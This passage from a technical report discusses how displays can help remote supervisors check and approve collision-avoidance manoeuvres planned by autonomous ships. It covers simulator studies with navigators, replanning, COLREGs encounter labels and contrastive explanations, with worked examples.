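| 6 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 18 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 24 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

For more than the first 12 minutes, the correct turn brings the ships closer together than doing nothing would, because own ship is turning towards the side the target is coming from. A supervisor who watches only the distance could think the manoeuvre is making things worse and cancel it. Even at 18 minutes, the distances in the two columns differ by only 0.3 miles, which is another reason not to end the drawing there.

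A fast-forward simulation moves all the ships along their predicted tracks. It is most useful for judging later parts of the plan, such as the return to the original course. If own ship returned to 000 degrees after six minutes, it would pass behind the target at only 0.29 nautical miles, hardly farther than if it had never turned. If it returned after 12 minutes on the new course, it would pass at 0.84 nautical miles. A simulation would show the ships converging again after an early return, whereas the same plan drawn as a route line could look reasonable.

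However, a simulation takes time to watch. At 60 times normal speed, 24 minutes of traffic plays in 24 seconds, which is a large part of a short countdown. The supervisor must also remember the ships' earlier positions, whereas time marks show every position at once.

An animation of what happens if neither ship acts would help the operator see whether own ship needs to manoeuvre at all. The ships would pass at 0.26 miles in this animation, compared with 1.4 miles in the plan shown beside it. The animation shows the danger that the manoeuvre removes, but it is not a forecast of what the other crew would do, because Rule 17 would eventually oblige the target to act if own ship did nothing.

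These properties favour showing time-marked tracks permanently and offering the simulation and the comparison on request. A static line alone seems insufficient, and one simulator study shows how it can mislead.

### Seven students and a route line

Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, tested what they considered minimal explainability. Seven final-year deck officer students, each with at least two years at sea, acted as ROC supervisors in charge of eight ships. They knew where the ships were but not what situation each one faced. When the system raised a red flag for a ship, the student went to its simulated bridge and had at least 60 seconds before a manoeuvre was due.

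An electronic chart on the bridge showed the surrounding ships and the proposed route as a dotted red line. The students could also use the radar, a second chart and the view from the windows. The autopilot followed the route unless they intervened, much as it would under a time-limited veto. The students did not know that an experienced navigator, not an AI, had chosen every route in advance.

Each student completed eight scenarios taken from documented traffic on a fjord in western Norway. In four of them, the advice was sub-optimal, meaning it would not have caused a collision but better solutions existed. Afterwards, the students answered a questionnaire by marking points on a line, and the researchers converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 100 per cent.

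| What the students rated | Mean | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of understanding how the system arrived at its suggestion | 59% | 21% and 78% |
| Understanding of how the system builds its SA | 40% | 11% and 69% |
| Importance of understanding the system's reasoning | 87% | 65% and 100% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 20% and 88% |
| Reliability | 61% | 19% and 98% |
| Trustworthiness | 58% | 32% and 71% |
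| Comfort in relying on it for critical decisions | 44% | 16% and 75% |
| Overall experience | 74% | 59% and 88% |

The 59 per cent is an average rating, slightly above the middle of the scale, not the share of students who understood the system. It may also overstate how much the route line explained. In interviews, the students said that the solution was self-explanatory once they had looked at the traffic and thought about the COLREGs. They were working out a reason themselves, which may not have been the actual reason for the route. The line did not show which vessels the system had detected or how, and the rating for that was much lower.

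Five of the seven students said that the suggestions were much harder to understand when own ship had to avoid more than one other ship. Almost all mentioned the same scenario, in which two ships approached from starboard. The students thought that the route turned to port and passed ahead of both. In fact own ship would have passed behind the first target and then turned to port to give the second more room.

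The mistake probably arose because a static line shows own ship's future positions alongside the targets' present ones. By the time own ship reached the part of the line that seemed to cross ahead of the first target, that target would have moved on. Marking the same moments on all three tracks would have shown this without any text. The route in this scenario was one of the sub-optimal ones, so a student could have been right to reject it while misunderstanding what it would do.

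All seven students asked for a trial function that would let them fast-forward to the outcome. They also discussed an on-demand animation with two windows, one for the suggested manoeuvre and one for no action. Four wanted to know which rules the system had applied and on what basis it rated the manoeuvre correct. Three wanted the system to mark the targets it had taken into account, and two wanted several options in order of priority.

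These wishes come from a small group of students who had seen only a route line, so they are better evidence of what was missing than of what would work. Madsen and colleagues report the students' opinions but not how often the students overrode the four weaker routes. The researchers later tested displays with more layers.

### What navigators thought of Wärtsilä's system

In another simulator study, navigators could use a function close to the one the students had asked for. Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, studied Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), a system from the marine technology company Wärtsilä. AIM suggests a change of course or speed, and its "play ahead" function simulates the result on the electronic chart. The 19 Swedish participants included officers, pilots, instructors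 and seven final-year students.

Each participant commanded one of three ships that met in the same simulated traffic. The three scenarios each lasted about 25 minutes and had calm weather and good visibility. Everyone navigated both with and without AIM. The researchers set the system to a CPA limit of 0.5 nautical miles and a TCPA limit of 20 to 24 minutes. They then interviewed the participants in groups.

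Participants said "play ahead" was the feature that contributed most to safety. Several called it an advanced trial manoeuvre. They valued it because they could see the possible consequences of a manoeuvre, estimate when to return to the original route and examine possible emergency manoeuvres. They also found AIM easy to use, and Aylward and colleagues suggest that it stood out because few maritime systems are designed around their users.

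Participants judged the suggestions largely by whether they matched their own plans. A match felt like confirmation from a colleague. If an early suggestion did not match, participants tended to dismiss the system and sometimes called it dangerous, but after early agreement they seemed more tolerant of later mismatches. This is worrying for a supervisor, because a run of sound plans could make a bad one easier to accept.

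Participants also described AIM as a "black box" and wanted to know how and why it had produced a suggestion. They found it blunt because it accounted for own ship's encounters but not those between the other ships. It also assumed the other ships would keep their course and speed, although in these scenarios other participants were steering them and could turn at any time. Some participants therefore wanted ships to exchange their planned routes.

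The study is good evidence that navigators like to see a manoeuvre played forward, but it did not measure whether this improved their decisions. Fifteen of the 19 were positive about automated decision support before they took part. The participants were also navigating their own ships and could follow each encounter from the start, so they may have needed less help than a remote supervisor called away from monitoring another ship.

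### Why the track keeps changing

AIM updates its suggestions as the traffic changes, as do most planners for autonomous vessels. Navigators are used to a route that stays fixed until someone edits it, but the track from a CAS comes from the latest calculation and may be replaced after only a few seconds.

In *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2019), Eriksen, Breivik and colleagues describe a short-range planner that ran every five seconds during tests in the Trondheimsfjord. MPC stands for model predictive control, which means planning ahead, carrying out the first part of the plan, then planning again. Each candidate track contains several manoeuvres, but the boat performs only the first. The planner Jose's team used also replans after every five seconds of travel. At that rate, a planner would run about 210 times between the start of the turn in the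 crossing encounter and the CPA.

*Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) describes a planner that guides a vessel along waypoints. At every time step, the planner checks whether a new encounter has begun, whether the waypoints need adjusting, and whether the current encounter has ended. Most of these checks should leave the existing plan unchanged. When the route does change, a display could show which of the three events caused it.

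Sensor noise can also change a plan when the actual situation has not changed. In earlier trials by the Trondheim group, errors in the radar's estimates of other vessels' course and speed made the boat change its planned manoeuvre repeatedly. The problem is likely to be worst just after own ship turns, because radar tracking can become much less accurate for a while after either vessel manoeuvres. This is also when a supervisor is checking that the turn is going as planned.

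The 2019 planner reduces this effect by adding a penalty whenever the first manoeuvre differs from the previous plan, so a new plan has to be clearly better to replace the old one. It penalises changes in speed and course separately, so a plan that changes one is still penalised for changing the other. The track can still move, as *Short-term ASV Collision Avoidance with Static and Moving Obstacles* (2019) explains, because the planner builds its candidates from the vessel's current state, and the exact track it chose last time may no longer be among them.

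Any smoothing should be done in the planner, where it steadies both the ship and the line on the screen. Smoothing only the displayed line would be simpler, but the supervisor would then see a track that the ship is not following, possibly for long enough to approve it.

Even a stable plan depends on how the system expects the targets to move. The Trondheim planner assumes that they keep their course and speed, which its designers consider reasonable for fairly short periods. Their example set of candidate tracks extends only 25 seconds ahead. A supervisor's display has to show the plan much further ahead, and the assumption is far less reliable over 18 minutes.

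Suppose own ship in the crossing encounter has been on its new course for six minutes when the target turns 30 degrees to port. Rule 17 requires a stand-on vessel in a crossing to avoid this turn if possible, but an anxious or inattentive officer might make it. The predicted CPA falls from 1.4 to 0.42 nautical miles and is about 11 minutes away. The original calculation was correct for the target's previous course.

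Designers can use better prediction models. The Trondheim team mentions estimating a target's rate of turn or using records of past traffic, and Zhang and colleagues report smoother predictions during abrupt manoeuvres from a model of this type. They also recommend indicating confidence clearly. In the drawing, a target's predicted track could widen with time, and own ship's track could fade after the first manoeuvre, because the planner has committed only to that manoeuvre.

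Own ship's predicted movement is uncertain too. A ship predictor pictured on Linköping University's *Explain yourself* page shows how different GPS filter settings change the prediction. A pilot can then see that part of the curve comes from how the software processes positions, not from the ship.

Jose's team had to handle replanning differently because they wanted to show a manoeuvre before it was due. Their software moves all the ships' predicted positions forward by five seconds, runs the planner again and repeats this until the planner first departs from the route or the predictions reach a time limit. This forecasts what the CAS would decide later, whereas a trial manoeuvre tests one fixed plan. Forecasting was easy in their study because the targets moved in straight lines and the system had their exact positions.

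A supervisor may need to see both the fixed plan, which is the one to approve, and the forecast, which shows how the CAS would probably behave afterwards, including when it would return to its route. The display has to label them clearly, because they can differ even when the system is working properly.

### Marking a changed plan

If a display redraws the track every five seconds without an alert, a supervisor who looks away for a minute may not realise that the plan has changed. But supervisors will soon ignore the alerts if every adjustment triggers one, so the designer has to decide which changes matter enough to need an alert.

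A change in planned course from 030 to 031 degrees does not alter the supervisor's judgement, so the display can just move the track. The manoeuvre becomes a different one if the ship will turn the other way, pass ahead of a target instead of behind it, or also change speed. It also counts as different if a new start time shortens the supervisor's countdown or the predicted CPA falls below the limit. None of the studies above tested these criteria, and the exact thresholds would have to come from trials with supervisors.

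After the target turns to port in the example, the CAS might plan a further turn to 060 degrees, which would restore a CPA of about 1.5 nautical miles. The display could keep the old track as a faint dashed line beside the new one and add a short note: "Plan changed: target turned to port. Course 030 to 060. CPA 0.4 without change, 1.5 with it." The dashed line should stay until the supervisor acknowledges the change, since a supervisor who was looking elsewhere would miss a brief flash.

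Approval has to apply to a particular plan. If the supervisor approved the turn to 030 degrees, the record should not suggest that they also approved 060. If every manoeuvre requires approval, the system should request approval again after a substantial change and show the time available beside the request. In an emergency, the CAS may have to act before it gets approval and mark the new track as unapproved.

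The ship can also leave its drawn track when the bottom planning layer takes over in an emergency. The long track, which normally comes from the middle layer, is then out of date. The display should show that an emergency manoeuvre is in progress so that the supervisor knows why the ship is off its track.

The software principles in IMO's MASS Code include "timely indicators of task status", which let operators verify how the system is performing. For a manoeuvre, these could be labels such as "planned", "turning" and "steady on new course", with the actual heading shown beside the planned one. The display should also show the time of the latest calculation, because if the data link fails, the last track stays on the screen and looks the same as a plan that has not needed to change.

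## Showing detected vessels and the system's reading of the rules

To judge whether the planned track is right, the supervisor has to know which vessels the CAS has detected and what duty towards each it has assigned to own ship. All seven students in the route-line study by Madsen and colleagues thought the system should show how it builds its SA. Those who asked which rule it had applied also wanted the facts behind it, such as the target's type and its aspect (the angle it presents to own ship).

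The design by van de Merwe and colleagues shows detected vessels and the system's reading of the rules in its analysis and input (acquisition) layers, in addition to the planned track.

### The analysis layer

In the concept drawing of a head-on encounter, a target turns red if own ship is on a collision course with it, meaning that the predicted distance at the closest point of approach (CPA) is below the minimum. A target turns orange if it poses no collision risk but matters during the avoiding manoeuvre.

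An orange mark is useful because a turn away from one ship can be a turn towards another. Suppose that in the crossing encounter a third ship lies 2 nautical miles due east of own ship, on the same course and at the same speed. The distance between them stays the same while own ship holds its course. If own ship turns to 030 degrees, the CPA with the third ship is about 0.5 nautical miles, reached 19 minutes later. An orange mark shows that the planner took the third ship into account, and a trial manoeuvre on the radar shows whether the planned turn leaves enough room. Without the mark, the supervisor has reason to suspect that the planner did not consider the ship.

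The colour shows risk but not which vessel must give way, so a vessel that must give way to own ship is just as red as one that own ship must avoid. The supervisor has to get the duty from the text beside the target, where the concept drawing uses two-letter codes such as "HO" for head-on and "MV" for motor vessel. The supervisor can check the encounter code against the target's bearing and vector on the radar, and the vessel type against a camera picture or the target's AIS message.

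A ring around own ship shows where it can manoeuvre within one vector length (six minutes, or 1.2 nautical miles at 12 knots). If the supervisor compares the ring with the chart and finds it open over a shoal or a buoy, the system is probably missing that hazard. But an open ring does not show that the rest of the plan is clear. The undetected fishing boat 2 miles along the planned turn, for instance, would lie beyond the ring.

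Tables beside the radar picture give further details of the targets and list the factors the system considered in determining a safe speed. Rule 6, in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*, lists six factors for every vessel, including visibility, traffic density, stopping distance and depth of water. It adds six for vessels with radar, including that the radar may not detect small craft at an adequate range. A supervisor can compare most of these entries with another source, such as the camera for visibility, the radar for traffic and the chart for depth.

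The table can reveal a false input, such as a visibility of 5 miles when the camera shows fog, but it can't show whether the system weighed the factors sensibly. Navigators consider the factors together, and tend to think of a safe speed as one at which they have control of the ship in the situation as a whole. A supervisor may therefore agree with every entry and still find the speed too high.

### The input layer

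The input layer puts a green circle around every target the system has detected and adds an initial classification of its type and encounter. The supervisor can compare the circles with the radar echoes underneath. An echo without a circle may be a missed vessel, rain or waves. If a circle has no echo, the target may be a ship detected only through AIS, or there may be no ship. At short range, a camera can often show what is there.

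Green is a questionable choice for these circles because many people read it as "safe", when here it only means "detected". A neutral colour would avoid that misreading. A busy harbour approach would also produce dozens of circles, and van de Merwe warns that transparency information can get lost among other information. The circles could be thin and pale enough to stay in the background, since the supervisor mostly needs to notice where one is missing.

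Designers can start with the sensor status information that ships' radars must already show. IMO's *Adoption of the revised performance standards for radar equipment* requires the display to indicate whether a target's data come from radar or AIS, and to mark absent AIS data as "missing". The radar must also alert the user when it loses a tracked target, when the picture freezes, and when a sensor such as the gyrocompass fails. These indications matter more ashore, where operators cannot check the display against the view from the ship's windows.

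Two faults in the target list are easy to overlook because the screen still looks normal. One can occur when radar and AIS report the same ship. By default, the radar combines the two reports into a single target and shows the AIS data. If the reports drift far enough apart, under the standard the radar shows two targets and raises no alarm. The supervisor then sees what looks like a second ship beside the first, and the CAS may plan around both.

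The other fault is target swap, in which the tracker attaches one ship's track to the echo of another ship close to it. The sign is a vector that swings suddenly although neither echo has turned. The trail of past positions helps because it shows where each echo has been.

### When five degrees reverse the duty

The encounter label depends on angles, so a small angle error near a boundary can change the label. The boundary between crossing and overtaking is the most troublesome, because own ship's duty changes there from standing on to keeping clear.

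Suppose own ship heads 329 degrees at 15 knots in good visibility. A power-driven target 3 nautical miles away, bearing 290 degrees, heads 000 degrees at 10 knots. If neither ship acts, they will reach a CPA close to zero in about 22 minutes. Own ship is approaching from behind and to the right of the target, on its starboard quarter.

Rule 13 measures the encounter from the target's side. Its limit for overtaking, 22.5 degrees behind the beam, lies 112.5 degrees from the target's bow. On this side of the target, the angle is

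angle from target's bow = bearing of target from own ship + 180° − target's heading

with 360 degrees subtracted if the result is larger than that. Here it is 290 + 180 − 0 = 470, or 110 degrees. Own ship is therefore crossing. The target has own ship on her starboard side and must give way, and own ship stands on.

Now suppose that the CAS has estimated the target's heading as 355 degrees instead of 000.

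| Target's heading according to the CAS | Own ship's angle from the target's bow | Encounter | Own ship's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000° | 110° | Crossing | Stand on |
| 355° | 115° | Overtaking | Keep clear |

The predicted CPA is below 0.2 nautical miles in both cases, so the target stays red and only the label and the duty change.

A type-approved radar may produce an error of this size. IMO requires radar to measure a target's true course to within 5 degrees, with 95 per cent probability, after three minutes of steady tracking. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the radar just meets this standard, when the measured angle is 110 degrees there is about a one in six chance that the true angle is more than 112.5. The error in the measured bearing, for which the standard allows up to 2 degrees, adds to this uncertainty.

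Radar also measures a ship's course over the ground, whereas the direction of its beam depends on its heading, which is where the bow points. A 1-knot current across the path of a 10-knot ship makes the two differ by almost 6 degrees, which is enough to change which ship must give way, even if the radar is perfect. AIS can transmit the heading from the target's own compass, so the supervisor needs to know whether the system used radar or AIS.

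A bare label hides all of this. "Crossing, stand on" looks the same at 110 degrees as at 60 degrees, where no plausible error could change it. A fuller label might read:

> Crossing, stand on (Rules 15 and 17). 110° from target's bow, overtaking above 112.5°. Heading from radar, ±5°.

The supervisor can now see that the margin is 2.5 degrees and the uncertainty is twice that. These figures also show that the CAS mislabelled the encounter. Under Rule 13, a vessel in any doubt about whether she is overtaking must assume that she is, so the label should have been "overtaking, keep clear", and own ship should not be waiting for the target to act.

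The U.S. Naval Institute's *Overtaking Situation* (1940) quotes an earlier version of the rule, which bases the presumption on the fact that by day a vessel cannot always know which side of the line she is on. Wrongly presuming that own ship is overtaking is also the less harmful mistake. If own ship keeps clear when it could have stood on, both ships may manoeuvre, which is awkward. If it stands on when it is overtaking, each ship may wait for the other.

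At night the supervisor can check the angle by camera, because a ship's sidelight gives way to its sternlight at the same angle that separates crossing from overtaking. From 110 degrees, own ship would see the target's green starboard sidelight, but from 115 degrees it would see only the white sternlight. Sidelights on ships of 50 metres or more must be visible for at least 3 miles, so the check might just work at the distance in the example. On smaller ships the minimum is 2 miles or less.

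The display should also keep showing the angle at which the encounter began. Under Rule 13, a later change in bearing does not turn an overtaking vessel into a crossing vessel, and she must keep clear until she is past. A CAS that recalculates its labels at every run could break this rule by switching from "overtaking" at 115° to "crossing" at 110° and then ceasing to give way. A label such as "overtaking since 14:05, first angle 115°" would make the error visible.

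The head-on boundary needs the same treatment. Under Rule 14, a vessel in doubt must assume that the encounter is head-on and turn to starboard. Zhang and colleagues recommend displays that trace the collision rule behind a decision, and a supervisor would gain most from such a display in these boundary cases. The planner may treat a rule as only one cost among several, as in the system that Jose and colleagues studied, but the supervisor still needs to see a definite duty that they can check.

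### Duties that one label cannot express

Van de Merwe and colleagues prepared 70 deliberately simple traffic situations to test their layers. Own ship was in conflict with only one vessel at a time and never had to give way and stand on at once. It could always manoeuvre normally, and the team left out weather and technical failures. These limits are sensible for a first experiment, but they exclude much of what makes labels difficult.

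#### Two targets, two duties

Another ship joins the original crossing encounter, in which own ship heads north and must give way to a target from the north-east. The new ship is 4 nautical miles away, bearing 315 degrees, and heads east at 11 knots. If nobody acts, it will pass within 0.17 nautical miles of own ship in about 15 minutes. It has own ship on its starboard side, so it must give way and own ship must hold course and speed.

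Own ship cannot both give way to the eastern target and stand on for the western one. The planned turn to 030 degrees would give a CPA of 1.4 nautical miles with the first target and 1.3 with the second, so it is a good manoeuvre for all three ships, but it departs from own ship's duty to stand on for the western target. A single "GW" beside own ship hides this. With a label on each target, the supervisor sees "give way" on one and "stand on" on the other, but still needs a line explaining the turn: "Turning for eastern target. Departs from stand-on duty to western target." The supervisor would then know to watch the western ship, whose officer may also be planning a turn.

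#### The stages of Rule 17

Without the eastern target, own ship would stand on. But "stand on" covers all three stages of Rule 17: holding course and speed, being allowed to act, and having to act.

The labels "stand on: hold", "stand on: may act" and "stand on: must act" would be clearer than a single "stand on" label because they show which stage the system has identified. The rule gives no distances or times for moving between stages, so the designers have to choose them. The display should show the threshold that applies, the time left before it is reached, and the evidence, for instance that the target has held 090 degrees for nine minutes.

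In the middle stage, the supervisor can also check whether the planned track turns to port, which Rule 17 requires a stand-on vessel in a crossing to avoid if possible.

#### Fog

In fog, where Rule 19 applies, a "stand on" label is wrong. In the 110-degree example, own ship would have to act if a close-quarters situation was developing. The angle would still matter, because Rule 19's restriction on turning to port does not apply to a vessel that own ship is overtaking.

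Fog is often patchy, so one target may be in sight while another is not. Each target therefore needs its own mark, either "in sight" or "radar only", because a single "restricted visibility" mark for the whole screen would be wrong for one of them. Under Rule 3, vessels are in sight of one another only when one can observe the other visually. The rule does not mention cameras, so the designer of a crewless ship has to decide what counts as seeing a vessel, and the display should make that choice clear to the supervisor.

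#### Vessels with special status

Under Rule 18, a power-driven vessel keeps out of the way of sailing vessels, vessels engaged in fishing, vessels restricted in their ability to manoeuvre, and vessels not under command, which are those that exceptional circumstances prevent from manoeuvring as the rules require. If the ship to the north-west is trawling, own ship has to give way to it even though it approaches from port, so mislabelling it as an ordinary power-driven vessel would reverse the duty.

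A vessel's type does not determine its status under the rules. A fishing boat has no privilege when it is heading home or trolling with lines that leave it free to manoeuvre, so "engaged in fishing" or "not fishing" would be a better label than "fishing vessel". AIS messages include a navigational status, but someone on board usually has to set it by hand and may forget to change it. Camera images of the vessel's lights and shapes are a useful second source.

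A vessel's status and the type of encounter can also suggest opposite duties. In one of the situations van de Merwe and colleagues discussed with navigators, a ship restricted in its ability to manoeuvre overtakes own ship. The status suggests that own ship should keep clear, but Rule 13 overrides Rule 18, so the overtaking ship must keep clear. A supervisor who sees only "restricted" may think the CAS is wrong to stand on. Displaying "Overtaken, stand on: Rule 13 overrides 18" would prevent a needless intervention.

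### Coastal traffic that departs from the rules

Even a correct label may be a poor guide to what the other vessel will do. Pleasure craft in Norwegian waters can be expected to deviate routinely from the crossing rules. Some incidents involving the Ole III, a small passenger vessel, arose partly because the two crews had different ideas of who had the right of way. The risk was higher when the Ole III handled a crossing actively, for example by keeping its course and speed, than when it used a more passive strategy.

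This record covers one small vessel, whose skippers may have chosen to hold course in the more difficult encounters. Still, it is a reason not to read "stand on" as "the other vessel will move". The display should show the duty separately from the forecast, as in "Stand on. Small craft, may not give way." The supervisor would then know to prepare early for the second stage of Rule 17.

Professional navigators also make manoeuvres that a plain reading of the rules would not suggest. Madsen (2024), in *Human centred design in ACAS*, contrasts human navigators with a CAS using the examples of giving way to a ship on the port side and speeding up to pass ahead of a ship to starboard. Either can be reasonable if done early enough. Rule 15 applies only when two crossing vessels are at risk of collision, so a small change of speed half an hour before the CPA may prevent any duty from arising, while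 the same change ten minutes before the CPA would be a breach.

The supervisor therefore has to see whether the ship is acting before a risk of collision exists. If own ship slows for a vessel on its port side and the display shows no encounter label, the action may look like a fault. A message such as "No risk of collision yet. Slowing to avoid an encounter" would explain it.

A system could learn the habits of regular traffic. In the fjord scenarios that Madsen and colleagues gave their students, own ship crossed a coastal ferry route. If records show that the ferry usually slows for crossing ships, the display could widen the ferry's predicted track and cite the records as the source. But the system should not silently treat a habit as a rule. Rule 2 allows departures necessary to avoid immediate danger, which is a much narrower exception than local custom, and a visiting ship may not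 know the custom. When the CAS departs from its assigned duty, the label should state both the duty and the reason for the departure.

### Errors a supervisor could spot

With both layers on the screen, four kinds of error leave visible signs.

| Error | Sign on the screen | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vessel | A radar echo, or a vessel on camera, without a detection circle | Radar echoes, camera |
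| Wrong type | "Motor vessel" beside a ship whose AIS status, lights or shapes indicate fishing or restricted ability to manoeuvre | AIS status, camera |
| Wrong encounter | The measured angle does not fit the label, or is closer to the limit than its uncertainty; the label changes while both ships hold their course | Target's heading, its sidelights or sternlight |
| Wrong duty | "Stand on" beside a radar-only target in fog, or beside a vessel engaged in fishing that is not overtaking; "give way" with no change in the planned track | Visibility, rule number, planned track |

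The first error is the hardest to spot, because the supervisor has to notice that something is missing. The system can help by marking strong echoes that it has not accepted as targets, perhaps with a small question mark. This would add clutter in bad weather, although the experiment in *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* found no effect of transparency on mental workload.

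A supervisor can more easily spot a wrong encounter type or duty if the label includes the angle and the rule, but only if the angle is right. When the CAS has the target's heading wrong, the angle, label, colour and planned track can all agree, so checking one against another may not reveal the error. The supervisor has to compare them with something the CAS did not calculate, such as the raw radar echo, the camera picture or information from a call to the other ship.

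## Showing the alternatives and explaining the choice

Even when the target list and labels are correct, a supervisor may not see why the CAS chose this manoeuvre. In the crossing encounter, own ship could keep clear by turning to starboard, turning to port or slowing down. Zhang and colleagues say a system should show the alternative actions along with its decision and reasoning.

If every change of course or speed took effect at once, the options would compare as follows:

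| Manoeuvre | CPA (nautical miles) | TCPA (minutes) | How the ships pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 000° at 12 knots | 0.26 | 22 | Own ship crosses 0.35 miles ahead of the target |
| Turn 30° to starboard | 1.4 | 18 | Own ship passes behind the target |
| Turn 30° to port | 2.0 | 29 | Own ship crosses 2.2 miles ahead of the target |
| Slow to 6 knots | 1.7 | 28 | Own ship passes behind the target |

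For the port turn, own ship's velocity becomes (−6, 10.39) knots, so **v** = (−5, −10.39). TCPA is 65.3 / 133 = 0.491 hours, and **r** + **v** × TCPA = (1.79, −0.86), so the ships pass 2.0 nautical miles apart.

The planned starboard turn has the smallest CPA of the three avoiding manoeuvres. A trial manoeuvre would show the supervisor all three distances, but not why the CAS chose this turn.

### Why this turn and not that one

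A contrastive explanation compares the chosen manoeuvre with a named alternative. Jose and colleagues base their use of it on social science research, which suggests that people who ask "why?" usually have another outcome in mind. Researchers call what happened the "fact" and the imagined alternative the "foil". The comparison keeps the explanation short because it can leave out everything the two manoeuvres share.

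The method needs a planner that records the manoeuvres it rejects. Jose and colleagues used one from *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection* (Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro, 2016). This planner simulates a fixed list of manoeuvres, gives each a penalty score and picks the one with the lowest. The minimum list combines 13 course offsets, from 90 degrees to port to 90 degrees to starboard in steps of 15, with four engine settings: keep speed, slow ahead, stop and full reverse. That makes 52 candidates, and allowing one later change in each would make 52² = 2,704.

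Jose's version gives every candidate seven costs. One is for the risk of collision with other vessels, and one is for breaking the COLREGs. A third, the transition cost, also relates to the COLREGs. Two penalise departures from the autopilot's course and speed, and two penalise changes from the previous course and speed.

In the formulas below, S is the traffic situation, T the list of candidates, τ one candidate and f(S, τ) one of its costs. "Argmin" means the item that gives the smallest value.

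1. **Add up the costs** of each candidate: φ(S, τ) = Σ f(S, τ).
2. **Choose the cheapest:** τ\* = argmin φ(S, τ), over all τ in T.
3. **Find the alternative.** A trait such as "port turn", "reduced speed" or "closer to the original route" narrows the list to T_alt. The alternative is the cheapest candidate left: τ_alt = argmin φ(S, τ), over all τ in T_alt.
4. **Keep the costs on which the chosen manoeuvre is better:** F_exp = {f : f(S, τ\*) < f(S, τ′)}, where τ′ is the alternative.
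5. **Pick the largest advantage:** f_exp = argmin [f(S, τ\*) − f(S, τ′)], over all f in F_exp.
6. **Translate it** into something a navigator uses, and put that into a sentence template. Collision risk becomes a CPA distance, a COLREGs cost becomes a rule number, and a departure from the planned course or speed becomes an offset.

The software repeats steps 4 to 6 with the original route as τ′, so the supervisor gets two comparisons. Choosing the best available port turn in step 3 also makes the comparison fair, since the CAS's plan is not compared with an absurd alternative.

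Step 6 is needed because the costs have no natural unit. The published translation list omits the two costs for changing the previous course and speed, so it is unclear what the supervisor would see if the largest advantage were in one of those costs.

### Costs for the crossing encounter

Johansen and colleagues calculate the collision cost from the relative velocity **v**, the predicted distance d and the time t until the vessels reach that distance:

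collision cost = K × |**v**|² × (1 / t)^p × (d_safe / d)^q, if d is no more than d_safe, and otherwise zero

K is a weight that can depend on vessel type. Typical values are p = 1 and q = 4, so halving the distance makes the cost 16 times as large. The planner uses the highest cost along the predicted tracks.

Suppose the planner has only the four candidates in the table above and d_safe is 2.5 nautical miles. In the illustrative costs below, the collision row follows the formula, scaled so that the starboard turn has a collision cost of 10, and the other rows are invented. The transition cost is zero throughout, and one row combines the two costs for changing the previous command.

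| Cost | Hold course | 30° to starboard | 30° to port | Slow to 6 knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 4,500 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Breaking the COLREGs | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Departure from planned speed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Departure from planned course | 0 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Change from previous command | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **4,600** | **20** | **115.5** | **26** |

The starboard turn has the lowest cost, so it becomes the plan. Holding course and turning to port both carry the COLREGs cost because own ship would cross ahead of the target, contrary to Rule 15. The port turn also has a slightly higher cost than an equal starboard turn, as in Johansen's planner.

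Compared with holding course, the plan has an advantage of 4,490 in collision risk and 100 in the COLREGs cost. The software picks the first and translates it into CPA. Compared with the port turn, the advantages are 100 for the COLREGs, 4 for the planned course and 1 for the previous command, so the software picks the rule. The supervisor might read:

> Turn to 030°. CPA 1.4 miles, against 0.26 on the original course.
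> Port turn rejected: Rule 15.

If the supervisor asks about reduced speed, the largest advantage is 20, for keeping to the planned speed, and the message becomes "Keeps 12 knots instead of 6".

### What a single reason leaves out

These messages don't show that the port turn would pass farther from the target. Step 4 discards every cost on which the alternative is better, so the method can report only points in the plan's favour. A supervisor who reads "Port turn rejected: Rule 15" could easily assume that the starboard turn also passes farther from the target.

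The omission matters most if the CAS has misclassified the encounter. Without the COLREGs cost, the port turn would total 15.5, lower than the starboard turn's 20. The choice between them therefore depends on the encounter classification, and a supervisor who knew that would check the classification first.

Designers could repair this by adding the largest disadvantage to the message. The same subtraction finds it, with the sign reversed:

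> Turn to 030°: CPA 1.4 miles, passes behind.
> Port turn to 330°: CPA 2.0 miles, but crosses 2.2 miles ahead (Rule 15).

This takes longer to read, and nobody has yet tested whether it helps supervisors judge plans better, but it shows a trade-off that the supervisor is responsible for approving.

The message about speed, "Keeps 12 knots instead of 6", has a different weakness, because it suggests that the turn was chosen to protect the timetable. A navigator would probably prefer the turn because the other crew can see it sooner, and Johansen and colleagues chose their weights to favour course changes, in line with Rule 8. But the planner calculates only a cost for leaving the planned speed, so the comparison doesn't show that reason. A designer could write it into the template for this cost.

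Weights also determine which advantage counts as the largest. If the designers doubled every collision cost, collision risk would appear in more messages, even where the ships and chosen manoeuvres stayed the same.

Finally, the reliability of a rule number depends on how the software tests for breaches of that rule. In Johansen's version, a candidate breaks Rule 15 if a target comes within a set distance while it is on own ship's starboard side, is not overtaking, and is on a course more than 68.5 degrees from own ship's. With a limit of 2.5 nautical miles, that test would flag slowing to 6 knots, even though the target would then cross 1.9 miles ahead of own ship, which is the outcome the rule is meant to produce. It would not flag a steady course of 330 degrees, because that is only 60 degrees from the target's course. The illustrative costs above assume a better test that checks which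 ship crosses ahead.

A supervisor would also need to see the distance limit the planner uses to count breaches. In one of Johansen's simulations, the planner turned the ship to port and passed ahead of five vessels coming from starboard, but counted no breach because the ship stayed farther than the limit from all of them. An officer on one of those vessels might still have considered it a breach. Adding the geometry to the message, as in "crosses 2.2 miles ahead", lets the supervisor apply the rule without relying on the software's test.

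### Four officers, four encounters

The four officers who tried Jose's display held, or had held, senior certificates. Each session lasted 30 to 45 minutes. After an introduction to contrastive explanations, the officers watched four videos of simulated traffic on a ferry route in calm weather. Each video began some time before the CAS was due to act. The officers could pause and rewind the videos, and they wrote down whether they accepted the plan.

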